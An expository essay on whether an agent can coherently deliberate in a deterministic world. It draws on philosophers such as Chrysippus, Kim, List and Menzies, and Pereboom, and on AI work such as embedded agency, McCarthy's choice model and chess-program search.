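# Reasoning about one's own decisions in a deterministic world

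## Why is it puzzling to reason about a decision that is already determined?

If the world is deterministic and people are wholly part of it, then what a person will decide follows from the state of the world long before she started thinking about the decision. Philosophers of free will have asked whether someone who believes this can still sensibly weigh her options. Decision theorists have asked what she may believe about her own choice while she is making it. The same problem has come up more recently in mathematical work on computer programs that reason from their own source code. Whether she would deserve praise or blame for the choice is a separate question.

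An everyday case adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* shows the difficulty. Ted is at home on a Saturday afternoon, a football game is starting on television, and he wonders whether to get up for a beer. He is a bit thirsty and has enjoyed a beer with the game on other Saturdays, but he would miss the first few minutes. He thinks it over, decides that the beer is worth it, and goes to the fridge. Ted would explain what he did by giving these reasons. A physicist who knew the laws of nature and the exact state of the whole world in 1900, and who could do the calculations, would explain it by showing that Ted's body moving to the fridge that afternoon is the only movement consistent with that state and those laws.

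The two accounts agree about everything that happens in the room, but they seem to conflict over what Ted was doing when he thought. Ted assumed that he might do either of two things and that his thinking would settle which. In the physicist's account, only one was ever possible, and the state of the world in 1900 had already settled it. Ted also compared getting up with staying put, but if the past and the laws together rule out his staying put, it is not obvious what he was comparing.

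Determinism is troubling partly because it traces Ted's decision back to a date as distant as 1900. His thirst and his memory of other Saturdays are prior events too, but they look harmless as causes of his getting up, more like good reasons for having a beer than outside forces beyond his control. The world of 1900 looks much more like an outside force. Yet it leads to Ted's going to the fridge only through the entire state of the world that afternoon, including his thirst, his memory and his thinking, so no separate chain of causes bypasses his mind.

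### Determinism, naturalism and deliberation

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. "Fixes" means that a complete description of the earlier state, together with the laws, logically entails a complete description of the later one. The earlier description must include even distant parts of the world. Suppose Mary stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star catches her eye. A month before, that starlight had not yet entered the solar system, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that time would not have entailed what she did.

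Nobody knows whether determinism is true. Quantum mechanics doesn't settle the question. Physicists normally take its basic law, the Schrödinger equation, to be deterministic. Some interpretations add a random "collapse" when someone makes a measurement, which introduces chance, but others do without the collapse. Even classical mechanics may not be fully deterministic. John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a dome of a certain shape that, under Newton's laws, may stay there forever or start to slide at any moment, though critics doubt that the dome is a properly Newtonian system. The puzzle about Ted requires only that we suppose determinism holds.

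According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), the term "naturalism" has no very precise meaning in philosophy. Here it means the view that agents and their reasoning are part of the physical world and obey its laws without exception. The case for it is largely historical. In the nineteenth century, physicists came to accept the conservation of energy, which left no room for spontaneous mental forces. In the twentieth, physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that required anything beyond the basic physical forces that also operate outside living bodies. Scientific opinion moved to what philosophers call the causal closure of the physical, the doctrine that every physical effect, including the movement of Ted's legs, has a fully physical cause.

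Either thesis can be true without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* calls laws "all-encompassing" if they apply to everything in spacetime, and gives angels and nonphysical minds as examples of what might escape them. A world whose physical laws were all-encompassing but probabilistic could satisfy naturalism without determinism. Belief in special mental forces was still common after physicists accepted the conservation of energy, provided that the forces followed strict laws, and a world with such forces could be deterministic even though its minds were not part of physics. Ted's predicament involves both theses, because determinism means that the result is fixed and naturalism means that his thinking is part of the process that leads to it.

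Deliberation is reasoning aimed at deciding among incompatible options. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso, 2020) adopts a definition like this from the philosopher Derk Pereboom and contrasts deliberation with forecasting. A forecaster wants a true belief about what will happen, whereas a deliberator wants to reach a decision and means her deliberation to help explain what she then does. Ted's wife, who knows him well, might consider much the same facts as Ted and conclude that he is about to get up. She would be treating his thirst as evidence of what he will do, while Ted treats it as a reason to get up.

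Most deliberation is about things like beer, the weather, or what to wear. It becomes reflective reasoning when the agent's own deliberation and choice are among the things reasoned about. Ted would be reasoning reflectively if he thought, "I always give in at about this point, so I will get up," or if he tried to learn from the physicist's notes what he was going to decide. Until then, he can forecast other people's choices and deliberate about his own, but once he reasons reflectively, he is forecasting and deliberating about the same choice.

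### Fate, prediction and chance

People new to determinism often take it to mean fatalism, the view that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. (Philosophers usually use "fatalism" for the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*.) The ancient Idle Argument relies on the popular sense. If you are fated to recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you consult a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you consult one. You are fated either to recover or not to, so the argument concludes that consulting a doctor is futile.

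The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied in the third century BC that you may be fated to recover as a result of seeing the doctor. That seems right, and the same applies to Ted. The world of 1900 entails that he will have a beer in his hand, but it does so by way of his thinking and his walk to the fridge. This doesn't imply that he would have had the beer if he had decided to stay on the sofa. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) accepts Chrysippus's reply but criticizes the popular definition of fatalism as the idea that human action has no influence on events. That idea is plainly false, since people can't divorce, for example, without first marrying. The article instead distinguishes fatalism from determinism on the grounds that fatalism makes no reference to causation. This disagreement is over the word "fatalism", and neither side thinks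 that determinism makes action useless.

Chrysippus's reply defeats the Idle Argument, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, fatalism could still make trouble for deliberation in some other way. Determinism could too. Saying that the patient recovered as a result of the visit seems to involve some claim about what would have happened without it, and in a deterministic world the past and the laws rule out the case without the visit. So the reply defends the usefulness of deliberation with a conditional claim that itself needs explaining.

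Predictability is the claim that someone could know the result in advance. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated it and determinism as one idea in a famous passage about an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature, and so could be certain of the whole past and future. Ted's physicist is a similar fictional figure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism, mathematical work since Laplace has shown that no finite being, nor even an infinite one that was part of the world, could have the computing power to predict the future of a world remotely like ours. Small systems can be unpredictable too. On an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle, two shots that start in almost the same direction follow wildly different paths after a few bounces, although each path is strictly determined. Ted's choice may therefore follow from the state of the world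 in 1900 even if nobody could ever work it out, and his wife may predict him rather well even in a world that is not deterministic. The impossibility of the calculation does not by itself solve the puzzle, though Ted's own ignorance of the result may matter a good deal to whether he can deliberate.

Random laws would not help Ted either. Suppose the state of his brain gave him a 70 per cent chance of getting up, and he got up. By supposition, nothing about Ted settled whether he would, and a chance event in his head is no more his doing than an event with causes that go back to 1900. *Statistical Determinism* describes this as the standard objection to libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Chance also does not make room for a non-physical mind to steer the body. On the quantum version of causal closure, prior physical circumstances fully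 fix the chances, and a separate mental cause would have to change those chances to have any effect.

### Agents outside and inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state the puzzle in a form that applies to any reasoner, human or not. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent called Alexei who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and observes it only on the screen, so the game is in effect a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of images. Alexei is clever enough to hold the whole game in his mind, and since he is not in it, he never has to think about himself. Mathematically, his problem is simple. Each available action *a* has a score *f(a)*, and he should take the action with the highest score.

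Emmy, the other agent, is inside the environment she is trying to affect. She has only that environment to work with, not a function, and her action is one more fact about it. Demski and Garrabrant say that because she will take only one action, it is unclear what it even means for her to choose one that is better than the rest. An agent in her position is an embedded agent. It is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of parts, can reason about itself and improve itself, and has no well-defined input and output channels. The lack of clear channels follows partly from the difference in size. An environment much larger than Emmy might contain a copy of her that behaves as she does, which would make it hard to say where her influence on the world begins.

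Much of the theory of rational choice has been about agents that are separate from the world they act on. The standard mathematical model of an ideal learner, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every environment that a computer program could generate and chooses the actions with the best average result. No program could carry out AIXI's calculations, so none of the environments it considers could contain AIXI itself.

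Ted deliberates as Alexei does, treating the afternoon as dependent on his choice. If he gets up, he gets a beer, and if he stays, he sees the opening minutes. The physicist instead describes Ted as an agent like Emmy. Much of the apparent conflict between Ted's account and the physicist's comes from these two different pictures of an agent.

The outside picture takes a lot for granted. According to MIRI's shorter version of the text, anyone who states a decision problem has already done most of the work, which is to divide the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole. We can imagine a different Ted on the sofa and ask how he would fare, but Ted cannot do this from where he sits, because he cannot observe how the afternoon depends on his choice. Demski and Garrabrant complain that nobody can yet write down in full what people are doing when they choose a ten-dollar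 bill over a five-dollar bill. They grant that people make this choice without difficulty, and they do not expect intelligent machines to be much troubled by foreknowledge of their own actions.

### What "coherent" could mean

Whether Ted can reason coherently about his decision depends on what coherence requires. The most familiar requirement is that his beliefs be consistent. Caruso makes this a condition of rational deliberation and gives the example of a man who believes that humans cannot fly, yet wonders whether to walk home or fly there by his own power. Levy, in *Determinist deliberations*, reports that many incompatibilists (philosophers who hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true) accuse determinists of a similar inconsistency. They argue that a determinist says her actions are determined but shows that she believes the opposite whenever she deliberates, even about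 what to wear.

Another question is whether an agent can predict its own choice. This has little to do with consistent beliefs, because the difficulty arises even for machines that have no beliefs. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers a device built to act against any prediction of its behaviour that is revealed to it. Such a device is physically possible and not hard to make. It could be fully deterministic, yet no prediction revealed to it would come true. Ted, if he is contrary enough, could act against the physicist's notes or his own forecast in the same way.

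Then there is the comparison of options, which can break down even when every belief is consistent and every prediction correct. Suppose that Ted is certain, rightly, that he will get up. A common way to evaluate an option is to ask how probable each result is given that one takes it, and the definition of that probability is

P(result | act) = P(result and act) / P(act).

Ted assigns zero probability to staying on the sofa, so applying the formula to that act means dividing zero by zero. He therefore cannot say what staying would be worth, and has no basis for judging that getting up is better, even though he has made no mistake about the world.

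The last requirement is that Ted's reasoning have a place in the physical explanation of what he did. If every movement of his legs has a fully physical cause, then his judgement that the beer was worth the trip must somehow be part of that cause. Many philosophers hold that the judgement is a brain state or is realised by one. If the judgement instead accompanied the neural activity but had no effect of its own, Ted's beliefs could still be consistent and his comparison well defined, but nothing he took to be a reason would have caused him to act.

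## If every step of my reasoning is caused, do I still choose for reasons?

Ted would say he got up because the beer was worth missing a few minutes of the game. If determinism is true, causes from before Ted was born led him to think so. Some philosophers have concluded that, if so, he could not have been responding to reasons at all. The oldest version of this argument is about the determinist's own belief in determinism.

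### Can a determinist have reasons for being one?

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, remarked that someone who says that everything happens by necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, because by his own account the denial happens by necessity too. His remark suggests an argument that determinism undermines itself:

1. If determinism is true, causes that existed before the determinist was born produced her belief in determinism.
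2. If such causes produced a belief, the believer does not hold it for reasons.
3. Therefore, if determinism is true, the determinist does not hold her belief in determinism for reasons.

Determinism could still be true, since someone can hold a true belief for no reason. But she could no longer claim both that determinism is true and that she has good reasons for believing it. Her opponent would have the same problem, because in a deterministic world the causes of his belief are just as old.

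According to Goff's *Panpsychism and Free Will*, the philosopher E. J. Lowe argued that if all our decisions result from prior causes, then normative facts (facts about what we have reason to do) play no role in explaining our behaviour. On this argument, anyone who thinks that people respond to reasons must accept that a person can cause something without any prior cause of her doing so. Goff does not endorse the argument outright but thinks it is not obviously unsound.

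We can hold a belief for reasons even if its causes began long ago. Suppose that one woman believes in determinism because a hypnotist planted the idea, and another because she read the arguments and checked them. If determinism is true, the causes of both beliefs go back indefinitely. But the first woman would have believed in determinism however bad the arguments were, while the second would have rejected it if she had found a serious mistake. The causes of the second woman's belief are sensitive to reasons. It makes sense to argue with someone whose opinions are caused in this way. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), an online essay about free will, points out that although determinism fixes what you will believe, the argument you are hearing is part of what fixes it.

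This reply defeats the argument in its numbered form, but I am not sure that it would have satisfied Lowe. A pocket calculator shows 12 for 7 + 5 and would have shown 13 for 7 + 6, so its display is sensitive to the sum. Engineers arranged the circuits to make it so, and the fact that 7 plus 5 is 12 does not itself cause the display to show 12. Evolution and education may similarly have arranged a person's brain so that she tends to believe what the evidence supports, although the fact that the evidence supports a belief does not itself cause her to hold it. A determinist can say that responding to reasons is nothing more than this, but would still have to explain what makes something a reason for a belief rather than just a cause of it. Lowe's alternative faces the standard objection to libertarianism, that an act without prior causes looks like a matter of chance.

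### Do the neurons leave an intention anything to do?

The reply to Epicurus also assumes that Ted's judgement was among the causes of his getting up. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that many people who accept naturalism are not entitled to assume this. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, give a version of his "exclusion argument" that concerns free action. Without the part about freedom, it goes roughly as follows:

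1. Any effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, that is, a physical condition that guarantees it.
2. Mental states are not identical to physical states but supervene on them, which means that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference.
3. If an effect has a sufficient physical cause, it has no other cause at the same time.
4. Therefore mental states do not cause actions.

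The third premise, the exclusion principle, makes an exception for independent causes that happen to coincide, as when two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment. Ted's judgement and his brain state are not independent, since the brain state brings the judgement with it. So if his brain state was enough to get him off the sofa, it seems that his judgement played no part in causing him to get up.

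Kim's own way out was to identify mental states with physical ones, so that there is only one cause and no competition. List and Menzies object that different brain states can realise the same mental state, in the sense that having any one of them is a way of being in it. If so, the mental state cannot be identical to any one of them. They reject the exclusion principle instead, because they think that it depends on the wrong idea of a cause. On their account, C causes E if two conditionals are true:

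- If C were to occur, E would occur.
- If C were not to occur, E would not occur.

A cause in this sense makes the difference between the effect happening and not happening. When boiling water breaks a flask, the exact positions and motions of all the molecules guarantee the break. But if they had been slightly different, the water would still have boiled and the flask would still have broken, so the exact arrangement fails the second conditional. The boiling passes both conditionals, since without it the flask would have stayed intact.

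List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, apply this to an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech. The team recorded individual neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. From the recordings, a computer program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. The recordings were average firing rates, and many different sequences of individual firings can produce the same average. So one intention, such as the intention to reach for a piece of fruit, can correspond to many patterns of firing. In a simplified version, with N11 as the pattern that actually occurred:

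| Pattern of firing | Intention that it realises | Action |
|---|---|---|
| N11 (actual) | I1: reach for the fruit | A1: reaches for the fruit |
| N12 | I1: reach for the fruit | A1: reaches for the fruit |
| N13 | I1: reach for the fruit | A1: reaches for the fruit |
| N21 | I2: reach for another target | A2: reaches for the other target |

The monkey's exact firing pattern, N11, guarantees that it reaches for the fruit (A1). But without N11, the monkey would probably have had another firing pattern, N12 or N13, and reached anyway, so N11 did not make the difference. Without the intention I1, it would not have reached. On this account, the intention caused the action and the exact firing pattern did not, even though the pattern was sufficient for the action, so the exclusion principle is false.

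Whether N11 or the intention makes the difference depends on what would have happened without N11. List and Menzies assume that another pattern would have realised the same intention, but they accept that this may not always be so. If a monkey made some very specific movement only when its neurons fired in exactly the pattern N11, then N11 would make the difference and the intention would not, because N12 could have realised the same intention without producing the movement. Whether intentions cause actions is therefore partly an empirical question. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) argues from neuroscience that behaviour depends mostly on what brain states mean to the organism rather than on their biochemical details, though Potter also denies that physics makes our choices inevitable.

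Kim answered this sort of reply by saying that he meant causation as production, as when one billiard ball pushes another, which he thought was a stronger relation than making a difference. List and Menzies complain that he never explained what production is. If it only means that the cause guarantees the effect under a wide range of conditions, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not getting pregnant. Their complaint seems fair, and in any case Ted mainly wants to know what made the difference, that is, whether he would have stayed on the sofa if he had judged the beer not worth the trip. This won't satisfy someone who wants the judgement itself to produce the movement.

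A physicalist could also combine the relevant patterns into one large physical state, "N11 or N12 or N13", which passes both tests just as the intention does. That would restore a physical cause in the brain, but I doubt it should worry Ted. A brain state that is present exactly when he intends to get up seems more like his intention described in physical terms than a competing cause.

In *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, Beebee (2017) is fairly confident that some defence of this kind works, but argues that a further problem remains. Many philosophers define a mental state by its causal role. Pain, for example, is a state that bodily damage typically causes and that typically leads to avoidance and cries. Beebee thinks that a property defined by its effects is badly suited to causing them. If a pill sends someone to sleep, its chemistry is responsible, and it is double-counting to add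 that its being sleep-inducing was responsible too. If intending to get up just means being in a state that typically causes getting up, the same applies to Ted's intention. Beebee allows that mental events cause actions and that mental properties are useful in explaining them. But her conclusion leaves open whether the event in Ted's head got him off the sofa because it was a judgement that the beer was worth it, or only because of its physical properties.

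### Why bother to deliberate?

Even if Ted's judgement caused him to get up, he might wonder why he should have bothered to make it when the result was already settled. This is the worry behind the ancient Idle Argument about the patient and the doctor. With determinism in place of fate, the argument is:

1. Either the past and the laws entail that I will recover, or they entail that I will not.
2. Whichever they entail will happen whether or not I see a doctor.
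3. Therefore there is no point in seeing a doctor.

The phrase "whether or not" is ambiguous. It can be read as a pair of material conditionals, a weak kind of conditional in which "if A, then B" is true whenever B is true. Suppose that I am going to recover. Then "if I see a doctor, I will recover" and "if I do not see a doctor, I will recover" are both true in this weak sense, but nothing follows about whether the visit is worthwhile. To show that the visit is pointless, "whether or not" would have to mean that I would recover even if I stayed at home, and the past and the laws of nature do not entail that.

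Chrysippus's reply, that the visit and the recovery may be fated together, denies this stronger reading. According to Cicero's *On Fate*, he distinguished simple events from joint ones. It might be fated that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, we cannot add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", just as we cannot say that a man will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. The distinction seems right for determinism too. Some illnesses will kill the patient whatever anyone does, and for those a doctor is useless, but determinism doesn't imply that every illness is like that. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares the fatalist to someone who thinks that running the wrong computer program is just as effective as running the right one, because either will produce some output.

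### A machine that chooses

Deliberation can therefore be useful in a deterministic world, but we still need to know what it consists of. Chess programs are a helpful example because we can inspect every step. Suppose a program is playing White, a bishop is attacking White's queen, and only three moves are worth listing. White can take a rook-protected pawn with the queen, retreat the queen to safety, or leave the queen where it is and push a pawn.

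The program makes each move on an internal copy of the board and lists Black's replies. It then scores every resulting position by counting pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. Since Black will presumably choose the reply that hurts White most, the value of a move *m* is the lowest score that any reply *r* can leave:

v(m) = min over r of s(m, r)

Here s(m, r) is White's net gain after the move and the reply. Taking the pawn gains 1, but Black's rook then takes the queen, so the value is 1 − 9 = −8. Pushing the other pawn loses the queen for nothing, which gives −9. Retreating gives 0. The program plays the move with the highest value, so it retreats.

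The program would retreat every time from this position, but its choice still depends on what the alternatives are worth. If nothing had protected the first pawn, taking it would have scored 1 and the program would have taken it. The bad moves are therefore part of the explanation for the retreat, even though the program never plays them.

McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, expresses this structure in a logical language that AI researchers use. John McCarthy was one of the founders of AI. He writes Result(a, s) for the situation that follows if the agent does *a* in situation *s*, and adds a rule for choosing between two actions:

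Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1 if the agent prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and otherwise a2

The theory of Result specifies what would follow from each action but not which action will occur, so it is not deterministic. Adding the rule for choosing makes the whole theory deterministic. In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" prefers more money to less and can end up with either two million dollars or one million. The formulas entail that John takes the two million, but deriving this requires comparing it with the one million he never gets.

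McCarthy adds that the results an agent computes when deciding are rough approximations, not complete states of the world. This helps explain what Ted was comparing if the past and the laws ruled out his staying put. He was comparing two simplified pictures of the afternoon, both of which existed in his head though only one came true.

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, calls a system that works like this a "choice machine". In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he imagines a virtual world run on a computer, where the program and its starting conditions fix everything that happens. An agent in this world can move right and get some fruit, or move left and fall off a cliff. It works out what would happen in each case, prefers the fruit and moves right. Drescher holds that choosing is just this process of selecting an action according to how desirable things would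 be if one took it. He argues that an outcome can be determined in advance and still be chosen, just as a computer really adds up a list of numbers even though the total was already determined. He also points out that anyone designing agents to achieve their goals would build them to choose in this way, since a fatalistic agent that saw no point in doing anything in particular would get less fruit.

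David McAllester, an AI professor, made a similar argument in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), a post on a computer science blog. He equated being free with having options, in the way a chess program has legal moves. One reader replied that a thrown rock would then have free will too, since it has the "option" of going one way or another. The objection works if having options only means that we can imagine more than one outcome. But a rock doesn't list different paths or compare where they lead, so it is not a choice machine.

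McCarthy draws the line in the same place, which means that whether something chooses depends on how it works inside and not just on what it does. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is so simple that a programmer could store the right move for every position in a table. A program that looked up its moves would play exactly like one that compared them, but in McCarthy's sense only the program that compared moves would be choosing. Ken Thompson built lookup programs for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. Much human action doesn't count as choosing either, because practice often replaces comparison with an automatic response.

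McCarthy thought that experiments could detect choice in animals. He proposed letting an ape push a prize left or right, so that the prize would bounce off six baffles and reach either that ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them could get the prize in the other 32 without further trial and error, it would probably be following the bounces in its mind.

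### What "could" means in a search

Ted believes he could stay on the sofa. If determinism is true and he is going to get up, it is hard to see how that belief can be correct. Yudkowsky's answer in *Possibility and Could-ness* draws on how simple planning programs work. Such a program starts with its current state and a set of actions, and keeps a growing list of states it has found a way to reach. If it can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the list without driving anywhere. When the goal appears on the list, the program has a plan.

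The planner has to treat its basic actions as available from the start, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky suggests that "could" refers to this kind of reachability, so "I could reach Berkeley" means that I have found a series of actions that would take me there if I carried them out. A programmer can't avoid the search by writing a program that directly outputs the only action it can output, because finding that action requires the search. The program has to compute what would follow if it did A and what would follow if it did B before it can compare them. Blum and Blum (2022), who describe a robot in a deterministic world, likewise base their account of free will on the fact that computation takes time.

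On this reading, a man who is not suicidal can truthfully say "I could jump off that cliff" even if it is physically impossible that he will. The jump is reachable in his search, and his brain is so constituted that he will never select it. Yudkowsky warns against confusing this with another use of the word. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that a heart attack has some probability, and it is quite different from "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to". (List defends a different view, on which an agent can have real alternatives even though physics allows only one future.)

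But an action's being reachable in the agent's search is not enough to make "I could" true. Suppose Ted's legs have gone numb without his noticing. Getting up is on his list of options, but he could not do it. A chess program with a mistake in its rules could likewise list an illegal move. The agent's model also has to be right about what would follow if it selected the action. That depends on the world as well as the search, and it is again a conditional about something that may never happen. Drescher says that a full defence of his view would need a theory of such conditionals, and that his talk does not provide one.

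### Choosing as the chooser sees it

McCarthy acknowledges that his theory takes a third-person point of view, and it does not require an agent to know that it has choices. We also view Drescher's example of the fruit and the cliff from outside. We can read the chess program's list of moves and their scores, and perhaps work out what it will play before it has finished. Ted has no such view of himself because he is in the middle of the calculation. He wants to know how to regard the options still on his list if he believes that all but one are already impossible.

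The chess program never has this problem, because it is not on the board it reasons about. Alexei is likewise outside his video game.

Yudkowsky does try to describe the search from the agent's side. He says that the label "reachable" feels like being able to go there any time you want, and that people mistake it for a feature of the world because they don't experience it as a label. McCarthy traces the sensation of free will to our ability to introspect on the stage at which we have identified our options. Both may be right about why Ted feels free. But a psychologist could make the same claims about him, and they would explain the feeling equally well whether or not he was entitled to believe that his options were open. (Jessica Taylor has criticised Drescher's account on related grounds.) Ted could accept both explanations and still not know whether he may believe, while he makes up his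 mind, that staying on the sofa is possible.

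## Must someone who deliberates believe that her options are open?

According to the philosophers Richard Taylor, Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen, Ted can't avoid believing that he could stay on the sofa, because nobody can weigh two options without taking herself to be able to do either. If Ted is also a determinist, they argue, he contradicts himself:

1. Anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B believes that she can do A and that she can do B.
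2. A determinist is committed to believing that she can do only one of them.
3. Therefore a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs.

If this argument works, nobody could consistently believe determinism while deciding what to do, though determinism could still be true. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) quotes van Inwagen's claim that rejecting free will means "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency". The idea goes back at least to Kant, who held that a rational being must regard its own will as free.

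Taylor and Ginet reach similar conclusions from different assumptions that a deliberator makes. Taylor begins with her assumption that the choice is up to her, and argues that she could not assume this if she thought that conditions beyond her control would produce the choice. Ginet begins with her assumption that her choice will be effective, and claims that determinism makes every choice ineffective. Kapitan replies that "effective" can mean two things. If it means that what she does depends on her choice, a determinist can believe that her choices are effective. If it means "undetermined", it is far from obvious that a deliberator has to believe that her choice will be effective.

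The second premise assumes that people in a deterministic world can do only what they actually do, and many determinists deny this. They may say, for example, that Ted can stay on the sofa because he would stay if he chose to. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that even if these determinists are wrong, a false belief need not be irrational. The ancient physician Galen could deliberate rationally about whether to bleed a patient, even though he wrongly believed that bleeding might help. Chevarie-Cossette therefore asks about a "leeway sceptic", someone who believes that she never has a real alternative. Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, instead assumes that determinism leaves people unable to do otherwise, and stipulates that a rational deliberator is not mistaken about this.

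Deliberation-compatibilists think that a person can deliberate rationally while believing that conditions beyond her control determine what she does. Many of them grant the second premise, at least for the sake of argument, and reject the first.

A determinist who deliberates does not contradict herself in the most obvious way. As Kapitan notes, she believes that whatever she does is already determined, but she does not believe this of any particular option. People don't deliberate about what they already believe they will do, but this shows at most that a deliberator lacks the belief that her doing A is determined. She would contradict her determinism only if she believed that her doing A is undetermined.

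Caruso thinks that choosing a shirt one morning nearly settles the question. He considered the weather and whom he might meet, chose a shirt, and believed in determinism throughout. He is more certain of these facts than of any philosophical argument against them. But he admits that an opponent can start from such an argument instead and conclude that he did not choose his shirt rationally. To make progress, deliberation-compatibilists have to explain what a deliberator must believe, if not that she can take each of her options.

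### The room with two doors

On the most obvious account, Ted's options may be open to him simply because, for all he knows, he might get up and he might stay. This kind of openness is compatible with determinism, since an option that the past and the laws of nature rule out can still be open to Ted if he can't work out his choice from the state of the world in 1900, and he can't.

Van Inwagen described a case in which ignorance does not seem to be enough for deliberation. A man is in a room with two doors. He believes one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. His beliefs are consistent with his leaving by either door, so if ignorance were all that deliberation required, he could deliberate about which door to leave by. But it seems he can't, because if he decides to leave by the left door, he may well find it locked. Dana Nelkin, who defends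 deliberation-compatibilism, accepts this verdict, though she thinks he can still deliberate about which door to try.

In a similar example from Taylor, a soldier knows that his superiors have posted the day's order about carrying arms and that he will have to obey it, but he has not seen the order. He can guess whether he will be carrying a weapon today, but he can't deliberate about whether to carry one.

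Chevarie-Cossette reports that almost everyone in the debate shares the intuition about such cases. But a determinist seems to be in the same position as the man whenever she chooses. She thinks that all but one of her options are closed, and she doesn't know which one is open. If he can't deliberate about which door to leave by, it is not obvious how she can deliberate about anything.

### Pereboom's two conditions

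Derk Pereboom's solution, which Caruso adopts, is to add a second condition to ignorance. Both conditions concern what the deliberator believes, not what is physically possible. The first is epistemic openness. To deliberate rationally among several incompatible acts, a person must meet two requirements for each of them:

- She is not certain that she will do it, and she is not certain that she will not.
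- Her doing it is consistent with every proposition that is settled for her in the context, or, if it is inconsistent with one of them, she does not believe that it is.

A proposition is settled for someone if she believes it and disregards any uncertainty she has about it. The last clause allows for oversights. Kapitan describes a Mr Hawkins who decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three. At 2.44 the plan has slipped his mind, and he starts wondering whether to play golf at three. Until his secretary reminds him a minute later, he can deliberate about golf because he hasn't noticed that it is inconsistent with something he still believes.

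The second condition is deliberative efficacy. Someone deliberating about whether to do A or B must believe both of the following:

- If her deliberation led her to judge that A was best, then under normal conditions she would do A on the basis of that deliberation.
- If her deliberation led her to judge that B was best, then under normal conditions she would do B on the basis of that deliberation.

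The man in the room satisfies epistemic openness but not deliberative efficacy. He knows that one of the doors is locked, though not which one, so he can't consistently believe of each door that he would leave by it if he judged that best. The soldier's position is similar, because he will follow the order whatever he judges best.

Ted, by contrast, can believe both conditionals. If he judged that the beer was worth the trip, he would get up, and if he judged that it wasn't, he would stay. Determinism gives him no reason to doubt either one. Suppose that the world of 1900 entails that he will judge the beer worth it. Then he will not judge that staying is best, but it may still be true that he would stay if he did. The man in the room believes that there is an obstacle between his judgement and one of the acts. A determinist believes only that earlier causes guarantee which judgement she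 will reach, and this leaves the connection between her judgement and her act intact. (Her belief in that connection is a belief about what would follow from a judgement that the past may rule out, so it raises the same question about conditionals as Chrysippus's reply to the Idle Argument.)

Kapitan had proposed a similar pair of conditions. A deliberator presumes that she would do an act if and only if she chose to. She also presumes that the act is contingent relative to her beliefs, meaning that they entail neither that she will do it nor that she won't. Two of his examples show why she needs both presumptions. In one, Nadia is in an ice cream shop and believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But she dislikes the taste and it would give her a horrible rash, and she believes these facts will cause her not to choose it. Her will would be effective, but chocolate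 is not an open option for her. In the other, a man knows that the only door of his room will either fly open at eleven or stay locked. Both outcomes are consistent with his beliefs, but he can't deliberate about whether to open the door at eleven, because his will has no effect on it. Kapitan also concludes that an omniscient being could not deliberate.

In Nelkin's version of the efficacy condition, as Cohen presents it, a deliberator must believe that her deliberation will explain why she takes one option rather than another, for example why she orders a salad rather than an appetizer. The man's deliberation can't explain why one door opened rather than the other.

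Chevarie-Cossette thinks conditions like Pereboom's require too much belief. In one example, James is deciding whether to walk to work by Oxford Street or Divinity Street. He has no definite belief that both streets are passable, but he assumes it in order to decide, which is reasonable because he has no reason to think either is blocked. On this view, the efficacy condition should require only that James not believe his decision would be ineffective. The amendment seems right, and it makes the condition slightly easier for a determinist to meet.

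### Does it matter where the obstacle is?

Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, calls Pereboom's defence the most sophisticated available but claims that Pereboom cannot explain the relevant difference between a situation in which deliberating would be irrational and one that a deliberation-compatibilist would consider suitable for it. On the explanation just given, the difference is whether the obstacle comes after the judgement or before it. Someone might well ask why this matters if the deliberator believes in both situations that all but one of her options are closed.

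In another of Kapitan's examples, Nadia has ruled out chocolate and has 32 flavours left. A local astrologer has told her that she is already determined not to choose a certain flavour, but not which one, and she believes this. Kapitan thinks that she can still sensibly deliberate, because she is hungry, she has definite likes and dislikes, she will order a flavour only if she chooses it, and thinking about it is the way to choose well.

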